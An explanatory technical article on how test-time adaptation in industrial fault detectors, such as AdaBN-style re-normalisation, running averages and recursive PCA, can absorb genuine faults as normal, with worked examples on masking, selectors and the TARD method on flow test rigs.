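# How test-time adaptation can teach a fault detector to treat faults as normal

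## Fault detection by residuals, and models that keep adapting after deployment

Fault detection in industrial monitoring aims to notice a malfunction in a machine, such as a blocked air line or a worn pump, early enough for someone to act on it. It uses a stream of sensor readings, such as pressures, temperatures, flow rates and motor currents. There are usually too few recorded faults to train a classifier on examples of each kind. Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, note that critical systems are designed to fail rarely and that degradation tends to develop slowly, so the recordings contain few faults or none. A newly installed machine has hardly any recordings at all.

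Engineers therefore usually train a model on healthy operation instead, and have it raise an alarm when new readings depart from that. Such a model detects anomalies, which are data points that depart from normal for any reason, whereas a fault is a real malfunction. Most of the difficulty comes from the many anomalies that are not faults.

### How a residual becomes an alarm

A common choice of model is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. Sun and Fink's version takes about two dozen process variables from a flow test rig, compresses them through layers of 50, 50 and 10 units, and then expands the ten numbers back through two layers of 50. Ten numbers are enough to encode two dozen readings only if the readings are related to one another, as a healthy machine's are, and training pushes the network to exploit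 those relationships.

Training uses only healthy data and adjusts the network's weights to minimise the mean squared difference between each sample $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The remaining difference, $r = \hat{x} - x$, is the residual, which stays small on healthy data. A fault tends to break the relations between sensors that the network relies on, so the reconstruction becomes inaccurate and the residual grows.

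A machine with many sensors yields many residuals, so the detector boils them down to one number per input, the anomaly score. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), which works on aircraft-engine data, averages the squared residuals over all $s$ sensors and all $w$ time steps in a window:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{sw}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\sum_{j=1}^{w}\left(x_{ij}-\hat{x}_{ij}\right)^2$$

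An alarm sounds when the score exceeds a threshold. The same study sets the threshold at $m + kd$, where $m$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on healthy data, and gives $k = 2.5$ as an example. A larger $k$ means fewer false alarms but more missed faults. If healthy scores followed a bell curve, about 0.6% of them would exceed the threshold at $k = 2.5$, or about nine false alarms a day at one reading a minute. Averages of squared errors are usually skewed, so the true rate has to be measured from the data. The engine study computes $m$ and $d$ on its training set. Sun and Fink describe using a healthy validation set held back from training. This is probably better, because a network tends to reconstruct its training samples slightly more accurately than new healthy data. They also smooth the score over a window of consecutive readings so that a single outlier does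 not set off the alarm.

*From Patterns to Threats* (2026), a study of cyber-physical systems, uses labelled anomalies as well as healthy data to set the threshold. It picks the threshold with the best F1 score on validation data. F1 weighs caught anomalies against false alarms, so calculating it requires labelled anomalies, which the operator of a new machine doesn't have.

### A pump at a new flow rate

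Suppose an autoencoder monitors a centrifugal pump that ran at one flow rate throughout the training period, with an outlet pressure near 5.0 bar. For simplicity, let the score be the size of the pressure residual. On healthy validation data, the score averages 0.05 bar with a standard deviation of 0.02 bar, so the rule above with $k = 2.5$ sets the threshold at 0.10 bar.

Now the operator opens a valve. The flow rises and the pressure falls, as it does in a healthy centrifugal pump, to 4.4 bar. The training data contained nothing like this, and the network still outputs about 5.0 bar. The residual stays at 0.6 bar, six times the threshold, so every reading raises a false alarm until somebody reduces the flow or switches the detector off. A real autoencoder might extrapolate part of the way, but a reconstruction of 4.7 bar would still leave a residual three times the threshold.

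A harmless change of this kind in what normal data look like after deployment is called a normality shift. The detector in the example is a frozen model, meaning that it does not change after deployment. *When Normality Shifts* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection in tabular data, describes the weakness formally. A detector is trained on normal samples, then applied to a test set of normal samples and a small fraction $\alpha$ of anomalies (the contamination fraction). Existing methods typically assume that the normal samples in the training and test sets follow the same distribution. When that assumption fails, a frozen model mistakes shifted normal samples for anomalies.

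Field results are usually milder than those from the toy pump. In *LSTM VS. Feed-Forward Autoencoders for Unsupervised Fault Detection in Hydraulic Pumps* (2026), three autoencoders caught virtually every anomaly and flagged about 5% of healthy samples. The false alarms were sporadic and often fell on days when the pump ran under conditions that the training data covered poorly. The 5% rate suggests that such days were few in that test, but they would be more common for equipment whose load and speed vary all the time. Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* that a change of operating conditions can produce reconstruction errors indistinguishable from those of a genuine fault.

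The simple remedies all have drawbacks. Raising the pump's threshold above 0.6 bar would stop the false alarms, but the detector would also miss any fault that changes the pressure by less than the new threshold. Collecting fresh healthy data and retraining would work, but it takes time, and someone has to confirm that the pump was healthy while the data was collected. Jensen and colleagues vary the threshold with the operating conditions, and another possibility is to adapt the model.

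### Updating a model on data that nobody has labelled

Test-time adaptation (TTA) means updating a trained model during use, from the unlabelled data that arrive. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, gave the strict version its usual definition: the method has the model's parameters and the incoming data to work with, and neither the original training data nor any labels. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey of the field, write the generic step as

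$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x_t;\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters when batch $x_t$ arrives, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $L$ is some loss that can do without labels. Some methods skip the gradient and simply re-estimate quantities inside the network. The best-known method of that sort is AdaBN. The best-known method with a gradient is Tent.

AdaBN acts on batch normalisation, a type of layer that Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. For each value $x$ passing through it, the layer computes

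$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a mean and a variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch, so each sample's output depends a little on the other samples in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output to depend only on the input once the network is in use, so after training their layer switches to stored values estimated over the training data.

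AdaBN partly undoes that decision. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, replaced the stored mean and variance with those of the new data and left $\gamma$, $\beta$ and all the weights unchanged. They hypothesised that the weights store knowledge about the task, while the normalisation statistics store what is specific to a dataset. In a pilot experiment with two image collections covering the same classes, a linear classifier could tell almost without error which collection a batch came from, using only the batch statistics inside a network. Average accuracy rose modestly, from 75.5% to 76.7%, on a benchmark of office objects photographed in three settings. But the method needs no labels and has nothing to tune, and *Domain Adaptive Transfer Learning for Fault Diagnosis* (2019) applied it to classifying machine faults.

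Suppose the pump's detector normalises its pressure input in this way and measures residuals on the normalised values. With a stored mean of 5.0 bar and standard deviation of 0.05, the new reading of 4.4 becomes $(4.4-5.0)/0.05 = -12$, far outside anything in training. Re-estimating the mean at the new flow rate changes the normalised reading to 0, and the false alarms stop. In a continuous stream, the usual practice is to blend each batch into a running average, $\mu \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\mu + \lambda\mu_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the mean of the current batch and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the average changes. The next section shows what happens to this average when part of the batch is faulty.

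Tent goes a step further, and it needs a classifier. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the entropy of those probabilities measures how undecided the prediction is:

$$H(\hat{y}) = -\sum_c p(\hat{y}_c)\log p(\hat{y}_c)$$

A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, a 90 to 10 split has 0.33, and a 99 to 1 split has 0.06. Wang and colleagues observed that on corrupted images the low-entropy predictions were more often correct, and concluded that confidence could be used in place of the missing labels. Tent discards the stored normalisation statistics, re-estimates them on each batch as AdaBN does, and then takes a gradient step that lowers the entropy of the batch's predictions. The step changes only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the normalisation layers, less than 1% of the model's parameters. Sharing these parameters across a whole batch also prevents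 a trivial solution. A method that could adjust a single prediction could drive its entropy to zero by giving all the probability to the class that was already most likely.

On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur and weather effects, Tent reduced the error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating the statistics alone. But when Wang and colleagues adapted a network trained on handwritten digits to photographed house numbers with Tent, the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

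The timing of Tent's updates matters for fault detection. The statistics it re-estimates from a batch affect its predictions on that same batch, whereas the gradient step comes after the prediction and takes effect only from the next batch.

Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, although *Tempora* (2026) still includes them among the nine it compares. According to a survey by Maharana and colleagues, current work favours teacher–student pairs (a slowly changing copy of the model supplies training targets for the copy that adapts), small add-on adapter modules, learned prompts, and methods that need no backpropagation. One reason is that transformers mostly normalise within a single sample, so there are no batch statistics to swap. Another is stability. When Tent runs without a reset through ten rounds of corrupted images on a small benchmark, it can end with an error above 50%,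 compared with 43.5% for the unadapted network.

### One stream, two kinds of change

The discussion so far assumes that the pump is healthy at 4.4 bar, but a worn impeller could also lower the pressure to 4.4 bar at the old flow rate. A detector that measures only pressure can't distinguish the two cases, and re-estimating the mean turns both readings into 0. An adapting model has absorbed a fault when it treats faulty data as normal, so that their anomaly scores fall. Sun and Fink warn that applying TTA to batches of unknown health can fit the model to faulty data and so shrink the residuals that would have exposed them.

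An update by gradient carries the same risk, and the algebra is even more direct. Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, write the anomaly score of a reading $x_i$ as its reconstruction loss $\ell(x_i,\hat{x}_i(\theta))$. The objective for updating the model is the average of that same loss over a window of $w$ readings, with a mask $m_i$ of ones and zeros that decides which readings count:

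$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=1}^{w} m_i\,\ell\big(x_i,\hat{x}_i(\theta)\big)$$

If a faulty reading gets a one in the mask, the update pushes down the same quantity that would have raised the alarm. The selector is the rule that sets the mask, and without labels it has to rely on something like the anomaly score itself. But healthy readings also have high scores after a normality shift, so a strict selector discards the data the model most needs, while a fault in its early stages has low scores and is let through.

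Faulty readings tend to come in long runs, so a model can go through a period of updating on faulty data even if nearly all its updates over a year use healthy data. Once a blockage starts, it is present in every reading until someone clears it, and the contamination fraction of a batch can rise from zero to 100% within a short time. In one of the recordings that Sun and Fink use, an air line stays blocked for 3,615 consecutive seconds out of 5,811. Experimenters induced that fault on purpose, so the proportion is a poor guide to ordinary plants, but many real faults would probably also continue without a break.

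A new normal condition can sometimes be distinguished from a new fault. A change of flow alters both the motor current and the pressure, and wear may alter them in a different ratio. The plant's control settings can also help. Sun and Fink separate control variables, such as the inflow that an operator chooses, from sensor measurements, and assume that a change in the controls alone does not indicate a fault. When such information is available, it can settle cases that are ambiguous from the raw data stream, but a method that adapts blindly to all incoming data does not use it.

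How a detector absorbs a fault depends on the signal it uses to detect faults. An autoencoder has no classes, so it has no class probabilities, and Wang and colleagues state that Tent requires a probabilistic model already trained on a supervised task. Entropy minimisation therefore does not apply to a residual detector as it stands. The risk to a residual detector comes from updating its statistics or its reconstruction, because both updates act directly on the residual.

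Entropy minimisation is risky for classifiers that use low confidence to flag unfamiliar inputs. If a network that knows ten kinds of object receives an eleventh, its prediction should be uncertain, but the entropy step pushes every uncertain prediction towards confidence. Maharana and colleagues acknowledge that most of the methods they survey assume no unknown classes will appear. The natural defence is to filter out uncertain samples before updating, but Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Test-Time Adaptation on Noisy Data* that predicted probabilities become inaccurate under the same shifts that make adaptation necessary.

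### Measuring detection

Accuracy is of little use when anomalies are rare. The data on broaching, a way of cutting metal, in *Spectrogram-Based CNN Autoencoder for One-Class Anomaly Detection in Machining Vibration Signals* (2026) contain 4,955 normal samples and 45 anomalous ones, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.1% of the time. Researchers mostly report three other measures.

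AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal sample. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC can be high even when most alarms are false. If 248 normal samples in the broaching data (5% of the normal samples) outscored every anomaly and the rest scored below every anomaly, AUROC would be 0.95, but catching all 45 anomalies would mean checking 293 alarms.

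AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, reveals this. Precision is the share of alarms that are real anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that raise an alarm. In the imagined case, AUPRC is only about 0.08. However, AUPRC values are not directly comparable between datasets with different shares of anomalies, because random scores give an AUPRC equal to that share, which is 0.009 in the broaching data and 0.5 in a test set that is half anomalous.

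F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one chosen threshold, so a low F1 doesn't show which of the two was low. In *From Noise to Knowledge* (2025), a study of sounds in a pumped-storage hydropower plant, a detector found all 43 anomalous samples but raised 150 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.36. A detector that found only ten of the 43 and raised no false alarms would have scored about the same, even though the two would perform very differently in a power plant. F1 also depends on how the threshold was chosen, and tuning it on labelled anomalies can overstate the performance of a method that would have no such labels in service. Point adjustment, a convention used for time series, can also inflate scores because it credits a detector with a whole anomalous stretch once it flags a single point in it. Mao and colleagues report AUPRC without point adjustment.

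The ranking measures, AUROC and AUPRC, also may not reveal a failure in a model that keeps adapting. If adaptation lowers every score by the same amount, for healthy and faulty data alike, the order of the scores stays the same, and so do AUROC and AUPRC. But the threshold is still where the engineers set it at deployment, so the scores for faulty data may no longer reach it.

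## The arithmetic of a running average that learns a fault

A detector with one sensor and no neural network is enough to show how absorption works. In this example, healthy readings have mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The detector rescales each batch by that batch's own mean and variance, as AdaBN does inside a network, and raises an alarm when a rescaled reading is above 3 or below −3. On a healthy batch, this is the usual three-sigma rule, and about 0.3% of normally distributed readings trigger it by chance. A fault then adds a constant $d$ to some of the readings, and the fraction affected, $e$, is the contamination fraction.

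### A batch rescaled by its own statistics

The faulty readings pull the batch mean from 0 to $ed$, and they also widen the batch. The average squared reading is $s^2$ for the healthy part and $s^2+d^2$ for the faulty part, which makes $s^2+ed^2$ overall. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of $s^2+e(1-e)d^2$. A typical faulty reading, which sits at $d$, therefore comes out of the rescaling as

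$$z_{\text{fault}}=\frac{(1-e)\,d}{\sqrt{s^2+e(1-e)\,d^2}}$$

and a typical healthy reading as $-ed$ over the same square root.

A frozen detector, which still uses the healthy mean and variance, gives a fault of $d = 6s$ a score of 6, twice the threshold. If the fault affects a tenth of the batch, the batch mean is $0.6s$ and the standard deviation is $2.06s$, so the typical faulty reading scores $5.4/2.06$, or about 2.6, which is below the threshold. The rescaling also shrinks the noise to about half its former size. If the noise is bell-shaped, roughly 22% of the faulty readings still exceed 3, compared with 99.9% under the frozen detector. A detector that smooths its scores over time, as Sun and Fink's does, would miss most of that 22%.

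At this level of contamination nearly all the damage comes from the variance. Moving the mean alone would have left a score of 5.4.

A bigger fault is hardly easier to detect, because as $d$ grows, $s^2$ becomes negligible under the square root, $d$ cancels, and the score approaches a ceiling of $\sqrt{(1-e)/e}$.

| Share of the batch that is faulty | Score of a $6s$ fault | Score of a $20s$ fault | Ceiling for any fault |
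|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.1 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 2.96 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The $6s$ fault drops below the threshold once it makes up about 7% of the batch. At 10% or more, a typical faulty reading cannot reach the threshold of 3, however large the fault.

When half the batch is faulty, faulty and healthy readings lie equally far from zero, on opposite sides. Above 50%, the healthy readings lie farther from zero than the faulty ones. In a batch that is 90% faulty, the $6s$ fault scores 0.3 and the remaining healthy readings score −2.6, so the healthy readings look like the anomalies. At 100%, every reading carries the same offset, so the batch mean equals $d$, the variance returns to $s^2$, and the fault no longer appears in the rescaled data.

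Rescaling preserves the order of the readings within a batch, so AUROC would not fall when a detector that looks only for high values fails. For a detector that responds to deviations in either direction, AUROC would fall to 0.5 when half the batch is faulty and below 0.5 when more than half is.

### Masking

Long before anyone adapted a neural network, statisticians knew this effect as masking, in which one outlier hides another. NIST, the American standards institute, defines the statistic in Grubbs' test, a standard check for a single outlier, as the largest deviation from the sample mean divided by the sample's standard deviation. Both the mean and the standard deviation are calculated from the data being tested, including any outliers. GraphPad's *The problem of masking* shows two small data sets that differ in one point. The test finds the outlier in the set that has one but finds neither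 outlier in the set that has two, although both are obvious to the eye.

Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, came across the ceiling by accident. They were studying more than 45,000 groups of disk drives, 14 drives to a group, and scored how busy each drive was against its own group's mean and standard deviation. The scores stopped dead at 3.474. The team that had supplied the data put the limit down to physical constraints, but it follows from the arithmetic. In a sample of $n$ readings with $k$ outliers, fewer than half of the total, no score can exceed

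$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(n-k)}{nk}}$$

which is 3.474 for $n=14$ and $k=1$. In a large batch this becomes the ceiling $\sqrt{(1-e)/e}$, with $e = k/n$. Two equally bad drives in a group of 14 can score at most 2.36, so a three-sigma alarm would miss both, and the storage system in question loses data when a third drive fails. The formula also gives the sample size needed for a chosen threshold. For five outliers to be able to reach a score of 4, the sample must contain at least 86 readings. (The paper prints 55, which does not agree with its own formula.)

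The classical remedy is to estimate what is normal using a method that a minority of bad points cannot distort. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), in its review of the literature on masking, describes a procedure that Atkinson proposed in 1986. It fits the model to subsamples with a median-based method, identifies suspect points, and then checks them one at a time. The one-sensor detector could similarly use the batch's median and median absolute deviation. In the batch that is 10% faulty, the $6s$ fault would then score about 5.1 and set off the alarm. But this works only while faulty readings are a minority of the batch. A blocked air line soon fills whole batches with faulty readings, and then the median is faulty too.

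### Steps and ramps against a running average

For a continuous stream, replace the batch mean with a running average. M2N2, a detector for time series, subtracts a running trend estimate of the same kind. Let the average $\mu$ have memory $g$, a number between 0 and 1, and let the detector score each reading $x$ before using it for the update

$$\mu \leftarrow g\mu+(1-g)\,x$$

This is the running average used in batch normalisation, with $\lambda = 1-g$. The residual is $x-\mu$, and the alarm threshold stays at $3s$. We ignore the noise for now to simplify the arithmetic.

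Suppose the sensor jumps by $d$ and stays there. The first faulty reading has the full residual $d$. Each update then closes a fraction $1-g$ of the remaining gap, so after $k$ updates the residual is

$$d\,g^{k}$$

With $g = 0.9$, a jump of $6s$ leaves $3.19s$ after six updates and $2.87s$ after seven. The alarm sounds for seven readings and then stops, though the machine is still broken. Absorption does no harm if the first alarm shuts the machine down. But if operators wait to see whether an alarm persists, which is sensible when a detector raises false alarms, they will mistake the fault for a glitch. When someone eventually repairs the machine, the readings return to 0 while the average is still at $6s$, so seven healthy readings set off the alarm.

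The alarm stops much sooner if the detector updates the variance as well. Suppose it also keeps a running average of squared residuals, with the same memory, and divides each residual by the square root of that average. The first faulty reading raises the variance from $s^2$ to $0.9s^2 + 0.1\times 36s^2 = 4.5s^2$. The second has a residual of $5.4s$ and a score of $5.4/2.12$, or about 2.5, so the alarm lasts for only one reading.

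Now let the fault develop gradually, so that the sensor drifts upward by $r$ per reading. Each new reading adds $r$ to the gap and each update multiplies the gap by $g$, so the residual follows

$$\text{new residual} = g\times\text{old residual}+r$$

Under a steady drift of $r$ per reading, the residual climbs towards $r/(1-g)$ and levels off, because at that value each update removes as much as the drift adds. The alarm therefore stays silent for any drift slower than the threshold times $1-g$ per reading. With $g=0.9$ and a threshold of $3s$, that limit is $0.3s$ per reading. A drift of $0.2s$ per reading never pushes the residual above $2s$, even after a hundred readings, when the sensor is $20s$ away from its healthy value. A frozen detector would have raised the alarm at the sixteenth reading.

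With noise, a residual that has settled at $2s$ would still cross the threshold in about one reading in six, and an attentive operator might notice. A slower drift of $0.05s$ per reading is harder to notice, because the residual settles at $0.5s$ and fewer than one reading in a hundred crosses the threshold.

A longer memory lets the detector catch slower faults, but it prolongs the false alarms after a harmless change, because the detector responds to a harmless step of $6s$ exactly as it does to a faulty one.

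| Memory $g$ | Readings for which a $6s$ step raises the alarm | Ramps slower than this never raise it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | $0.3s$ per reading |
| 0.99 | 69 | $0.03s$ per reading |
| 0.999 | 693 | $0.003s$ per reading |

Making the detector ten times more sensitive to ramps also makes the spell of false alarms roughly ten times longer. No choice of $g$ avoids this tradeoff, because a detector with one sensor cannot distinguish a harmless drift from a harmful one of the same slope. Even with the longest memory in the table and one update a second, a $6s$ step that lasted 3,615 seconds, as long as the air-line blockage on Sun and Fink's rig, would raise no alarm for the last four-fifths of its duration.

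### Adaptive process monitoring

Chemical engineers ran into this trade-off about two decades before Tent. Their usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds a few weighted sums of the sensors that account for most of the variation in healthy data. The residual is whatever those sums cannot reproduce, so PCA works roughly like a linear autoencoder. *Recursive PCA for adaptive process monitoring*, by Li, Yue and colleagues, proposed two algorithms that update the model as data arrive, so that slow, normal changes in a plant stop causing false alarms. Wang, Kruger and Lennox (2003) summarise the results in *Recursive partial least squares algorithms for monitoring complex industrial processes*. On an annealing process in semiconductor manufacturing, they report, fixed PCA raised an unacceptable number of false alarms, whereas the recursive version with adaptive alarm limits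 eliminated them and still detected the abnormal events.

Wang, Kruger and Lennox were less sure about the general case. Their own method re-estimates the alarm limits over a moving window, and they warn that it may adapt to abnormal behaviour if the window is too short and cause false alarms if the window is too long. They raise the same objection to an earlier scheme by Wold (1994), which weights recent observations more heavily. Parameters that let the model follow strong variations in the process may leave it insensitive to faults, and parameters that keep it sensitive to faults may stop it following those variations. Wold had proposed keeping older models and using them to restrain the updates. Wang, Kruger and Lennox reply that this may not help when the process itself changes, because the old models no longer describe the relations between the variables. They think the scheme may be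 hard to use without prior knowledge of abnormal behaviour.

One simulation in the paper shows how similar normal drift and a developing fault can look. It produced 1,000 readings from a process with two inputs and two outputs. A model was fitted to the first 200, and after the 500th, one of the coefficients linking inputs to outputs rose by 0.005 per reading. The fixed model's residuals soon exceeded their limits. The paper treats this drift as normal change over time, so it counts the alarms as false. But a slowly fouling valve could alter a coefficient in the same way, and then the alarms would be correct.

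In later work, *Process Monitoring Approach Using Fast Moving Window PCA*, Wang, Kruger and Irwin (2005) scored each new observation with the model as it stood $N$ steps earlier, and reported that this improved the detection of slowly developing drifts. The one-sensor arithmetic shows why. During a ramp, an average that is $N$ updates old lags by a further $rN$, so the residual settles at $r/(1-g)+rN$. With $g=0.9$ and $N=20$, the slowest ramp that raises an alarm falls from $0.3s$ to $0.1s$ per reading. But a $6s$ step, harmless or not, now raises the alarm for 27 readings instead of 7. A longer memory with the same ramp limit would raise it for 21. In this toy case, the delay's only advantage over a longer memory is that it keeps the residual of a step fault at full strength for twenty readings, which makes the fault easier to see. A moving-window PCA model tracks the correlations between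 sensors as well as their averages, so the comparison may come out differently there.

### A selector, and the harmless step it locks out

A selector can let the one-sensor detector update its average only when the residual is below the alarm threshold. After the $6s$ step, every faulty reading has a residual of $6s$, so the selector rejects it, the average stays where it was, and the alarm keeps sounding until someone responds. Fast ramps also become easier to catch, because the average stops updating once the residual passes $3s$, and the gap then grows with every reading.

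The selector does not stop the average from following a slow ramp. A drift below $0.3s$ per reading never produces a residual of $3s$, so every reading passes. A selector that shares its threshold with the alarm blocks only readings that have already set off the alarm. A stricter selector that accepted only residuals below $1s$ would lower the ramp limit to $0.1s$ per reading, but it would discard about a third of the healthy readings and reject smaller harmless steps.

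The selector causes problems when a harmless change shifts the reading in a step. If an operator opens a valve and the healthy reading moves by $6s$, the selector rejects the new readings just as it rejected the faulty ones, so the average stays where it was and the false alarms continue indefinitely. The detector then behaves like a frozen model on the kind of change that adaptation was supposed to handle.

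This lock-out is permanent in the noise-free sums, but noise can end it. If the noise is bell-shaped and independent between readings, at first about one reading in 740 after a $6s$ step is low enough to pass the selector. Each reading that passes moves the average a little towards the new level, which makes the next pass more likely. The average catches up after roughly 1,400 readings, or about a day at one reading a minute. The same happens when the step is a fault, so the selector protects against a $6s$ step fault only temporarily. For an $8s$ step, the first reading to pass takes about six years to arrive at the same rate.

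Video surveillance has the same problem. Background subtraction keeps a model of what each pixel shows when nothing is happening and flags whatever differs. In *ViBe*, Barnich and Van Droogenbroeck review methods that adapt too readily and methods that adapt too little. One popular method fits a mixture of bell curves to each pixel's recent values and may adapt to the targets it should detect. Another stores a compressed list of background values and updates them as the light changes, but it cannot add new ones, which causes trouble when a parked car drives off and leaves a permanently empty space. ViBe copies values from pixels it classifies as background into the models of neighbouring pixels, and it absorbs newly uncovered background faster than an object that has stopped moving. The same asymmetry would be useful in a fault detector, but ViBe relies on neighbouring pixels, which a single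 sensor lacks.

Another solution is to let alarms trigger an update. Portnoy, Melendez and colleagues (2016), in *An improved weighted recursive PCA algorithm for adaptive fault detection*, update their model when the false alarm rate rises. This would end the lock-out of the valve-opening step. But we can call an alarm false only if we know that the machine is healthy. A rule that treated every long run of alarms as false would also absorb the step fault.

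### How far the average can drift

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far a detector of this type can move in the worst case, when an adversary chooses the bad readings. Their detector measures each input's distance from a running mean and updates the mean only with inputs within a fixed radius, so it is a many-dimensional version of the one-sensor detector with a selector. If the mean weights everything it has received equally, its displacement grows only with the logarithm of the number of bad readings. But it also follows harmless changes more and more slowly, which removes most of the benefit of adapting. With a fixed window of $n$ readings, the displacement grows linearly, by one radius for every $n$ bad readings. This is the same as the ramp limit, since a radius of $3s$ and a window of 10 give $0.3s$ per reading.

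The bounds become far more comfortable when bad readings make up only a fraction $\nu$ of the stream, because the healthy ones keep pulling the mean back. The expected displacement then stays below

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

radii, however long the process continues. That is about 0.05 of a radius when 5% of the readings are bad. Kloft and Laskov derive this cap on the assumption that the detector goes on accepting every healthy reading. They then drop the assumption and show that nearly the same cap holds if the system suspends updates and reloads a safe state whenever false alarms exceed a small limit.

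A small $\nu$ is reasonable for network traffic, their application, because an outsider would struggle to supply most of the requests a busy server receives. But when a machine has a persistent fault, $\nu$ goes to 1 and the cap goes to infinity. The stream then has no healthy readings left, so there are no false alarms to trigger the suspension either. Nobody controls the fault, though, and a blockage or a worn bearing would only by coincidence develop at the pace that moves the average furthest without an alarm.

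### What a deep network adds

A real detector also uses the relations between its sensors. Suppose flow and pressure each have mean 0 and variance 1 after rescaling, with a correlation of −0.9, and the network predicts pressure as −0.9 times flow. On healthy data the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.44. Suppose a fault then stops the pressure from responding to the flow, without changing the mean or variance of either. Re-estimating the means and variances therefore changes nothing, and the standard deviation of the error rises to 1.35, about three times its healthy value. The one-sensor calculations thus overstate how much adaptation hides faults that break a relation between sensors. They are most accurate when the fault shifts or stretches a signal and leaves its relations to the others intact.

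Gradient updates can change the relations as well. In the same example, a model retrained on faulty data would learn to ignore the flow, which would bring the error down from 1.35 to 1, still more than twice the healthy level. An autoencoder could reduce the error further, since it receives the pressure as an input and may learn to copy it. Masking has a counterpart here too. *A new graphical tool of outliers detection in regression models* (2007) notes that when a data set has several outliers, they may have small residuals in a least-squares fit because they have pulled the fitted line towards them. A network can fit many more shapes than a line can, but how quickly it adapts to a fault depends on its learning rate, its size and how closely the fault resembles something it can already reconstruct, so no single number plays the role of $g$.

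The position of the normalisation layers also matters. A deep network may normalise at every layer and apply nonlinear functions in between, so an offset of $6s$ at one sensor can reach the later layers as a large shift in some channels and none in others. Re-estimated statistics remove only the part that looks like a shift or a stretch in each channel. The residual also depends on what the detector compares. If it measures the error on the rescaled input, re-estimation at the input can completely erase a constant fault, as in the one-sensor case. If it compares the reconstruction with the raw sensor reading, which still contains the fault, the residual shrinks only if the adapted network reproduces the faulty value. Changing the statistics in the network's hidden layers might move the output closer to that value or further from it.

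## Batch normalisation and the TARD method on two flow test rigs

A newly installed pump may have a few weeks of healthy recordings, while an older pump of similar design has years of them. Engineers can train a detector on the older pump (the source) and run it on the new one (the target). But the detector raises false alarms because the two pumps work under somewhat different conditions and the target's conditions keep changing. Test-time adaptation seems like a natural way to prevent these false alarms.

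Sun and Fink, at the Swiss university EPFL, argue that AdaBN is unsuitable for a detector based on residuals. They write that when a batch contains a fault, AdaBN ends up "inevitably fitting the distribution of abnormal data points". They add that most adaptation methods also rely on labelled source data, to train the model and to keep it from overfitting the incoming batch. Tent needs labels only for the initial training. A detector trained only on healthy data has no such labels.

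The paper's method, TARD (Test-time domain Adaptation for Robust fault Detection), still adapts to every batch, but only through the variables an operator controls.

### An earlier trial on working pumps

In 2024 Sun and Fink, with two co-authors from the pump maker Sulzer, tried a forerunner of TARD on pumps in service. The pumps moved heat-transfer fluid at two stations, and the recorded faults were leaking or replaced seals. The team trained an autoencoder on twelve months of healthy data from one pump and transferred it to four others. For each of these, they used three months of healthy data for adaptation and one month for validation.

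On one of the four pumps, AdaBN cut the false alarm rate from 15% to 3% and still flagged the seal fault two weeks before the operators recorded it. On two other pumps, the unadapted detector flagged a leak in the secondary seal one or two days ahead, and AdaBN gave no warning. This is consistent with absorption, but the evidence is weak because in both cases the unadapted detector had flagged only a single day in the fortnight before the leak. Both methods missed the remaining four faults. The forerunner of TARD caught all seven, but it had a 7% false alarm rate on one pump where the other methods raised no false alarms.

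### How TARD works

TARD first splits the inputs into control variables $w$, which operators or the control system set, and sensor measurements $x$. On the first of the two test rigs, $w$ is the flow rates of air and water into the rig, and $x$ is 22 other readings: pressures, levels, temperatures, densities, valve positions and a pump current.

An autoencoder $f$ then learns from the healthy source data. It receives both $x$ and $w$ but reconstructs only $x$. The flow rates $w$ help it predict what the sensors should read, but they have no residual of their own, so a change of flow cannot raise an alarm by itself.

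After this training, the autoencoder stays fixed. A much smaller network $h$, the adaptive module, learns from a few healthy target samples to predict the error that the autoencoder makes on the new machine. TARD adds this correction to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = f(x,w) + h(w)$$

The module has two layers, with batch normalisation after the first. At test time its weights stay fixed too, and the method adapts only by updating the normalisation layer's mean and variance from the incoming batches.

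Sun and Fink say in one passage that the module takes both the predicted values and the control variables as input, and in the next that it processes only the control variables. The formula above follows the second description. If the module also used the predicted values, a fault could reach the adapting layer through them, because they come from an autoencoder that takes the sensor measurements as input. With control variables alone, a fault can influence the correction only by changing $w$.

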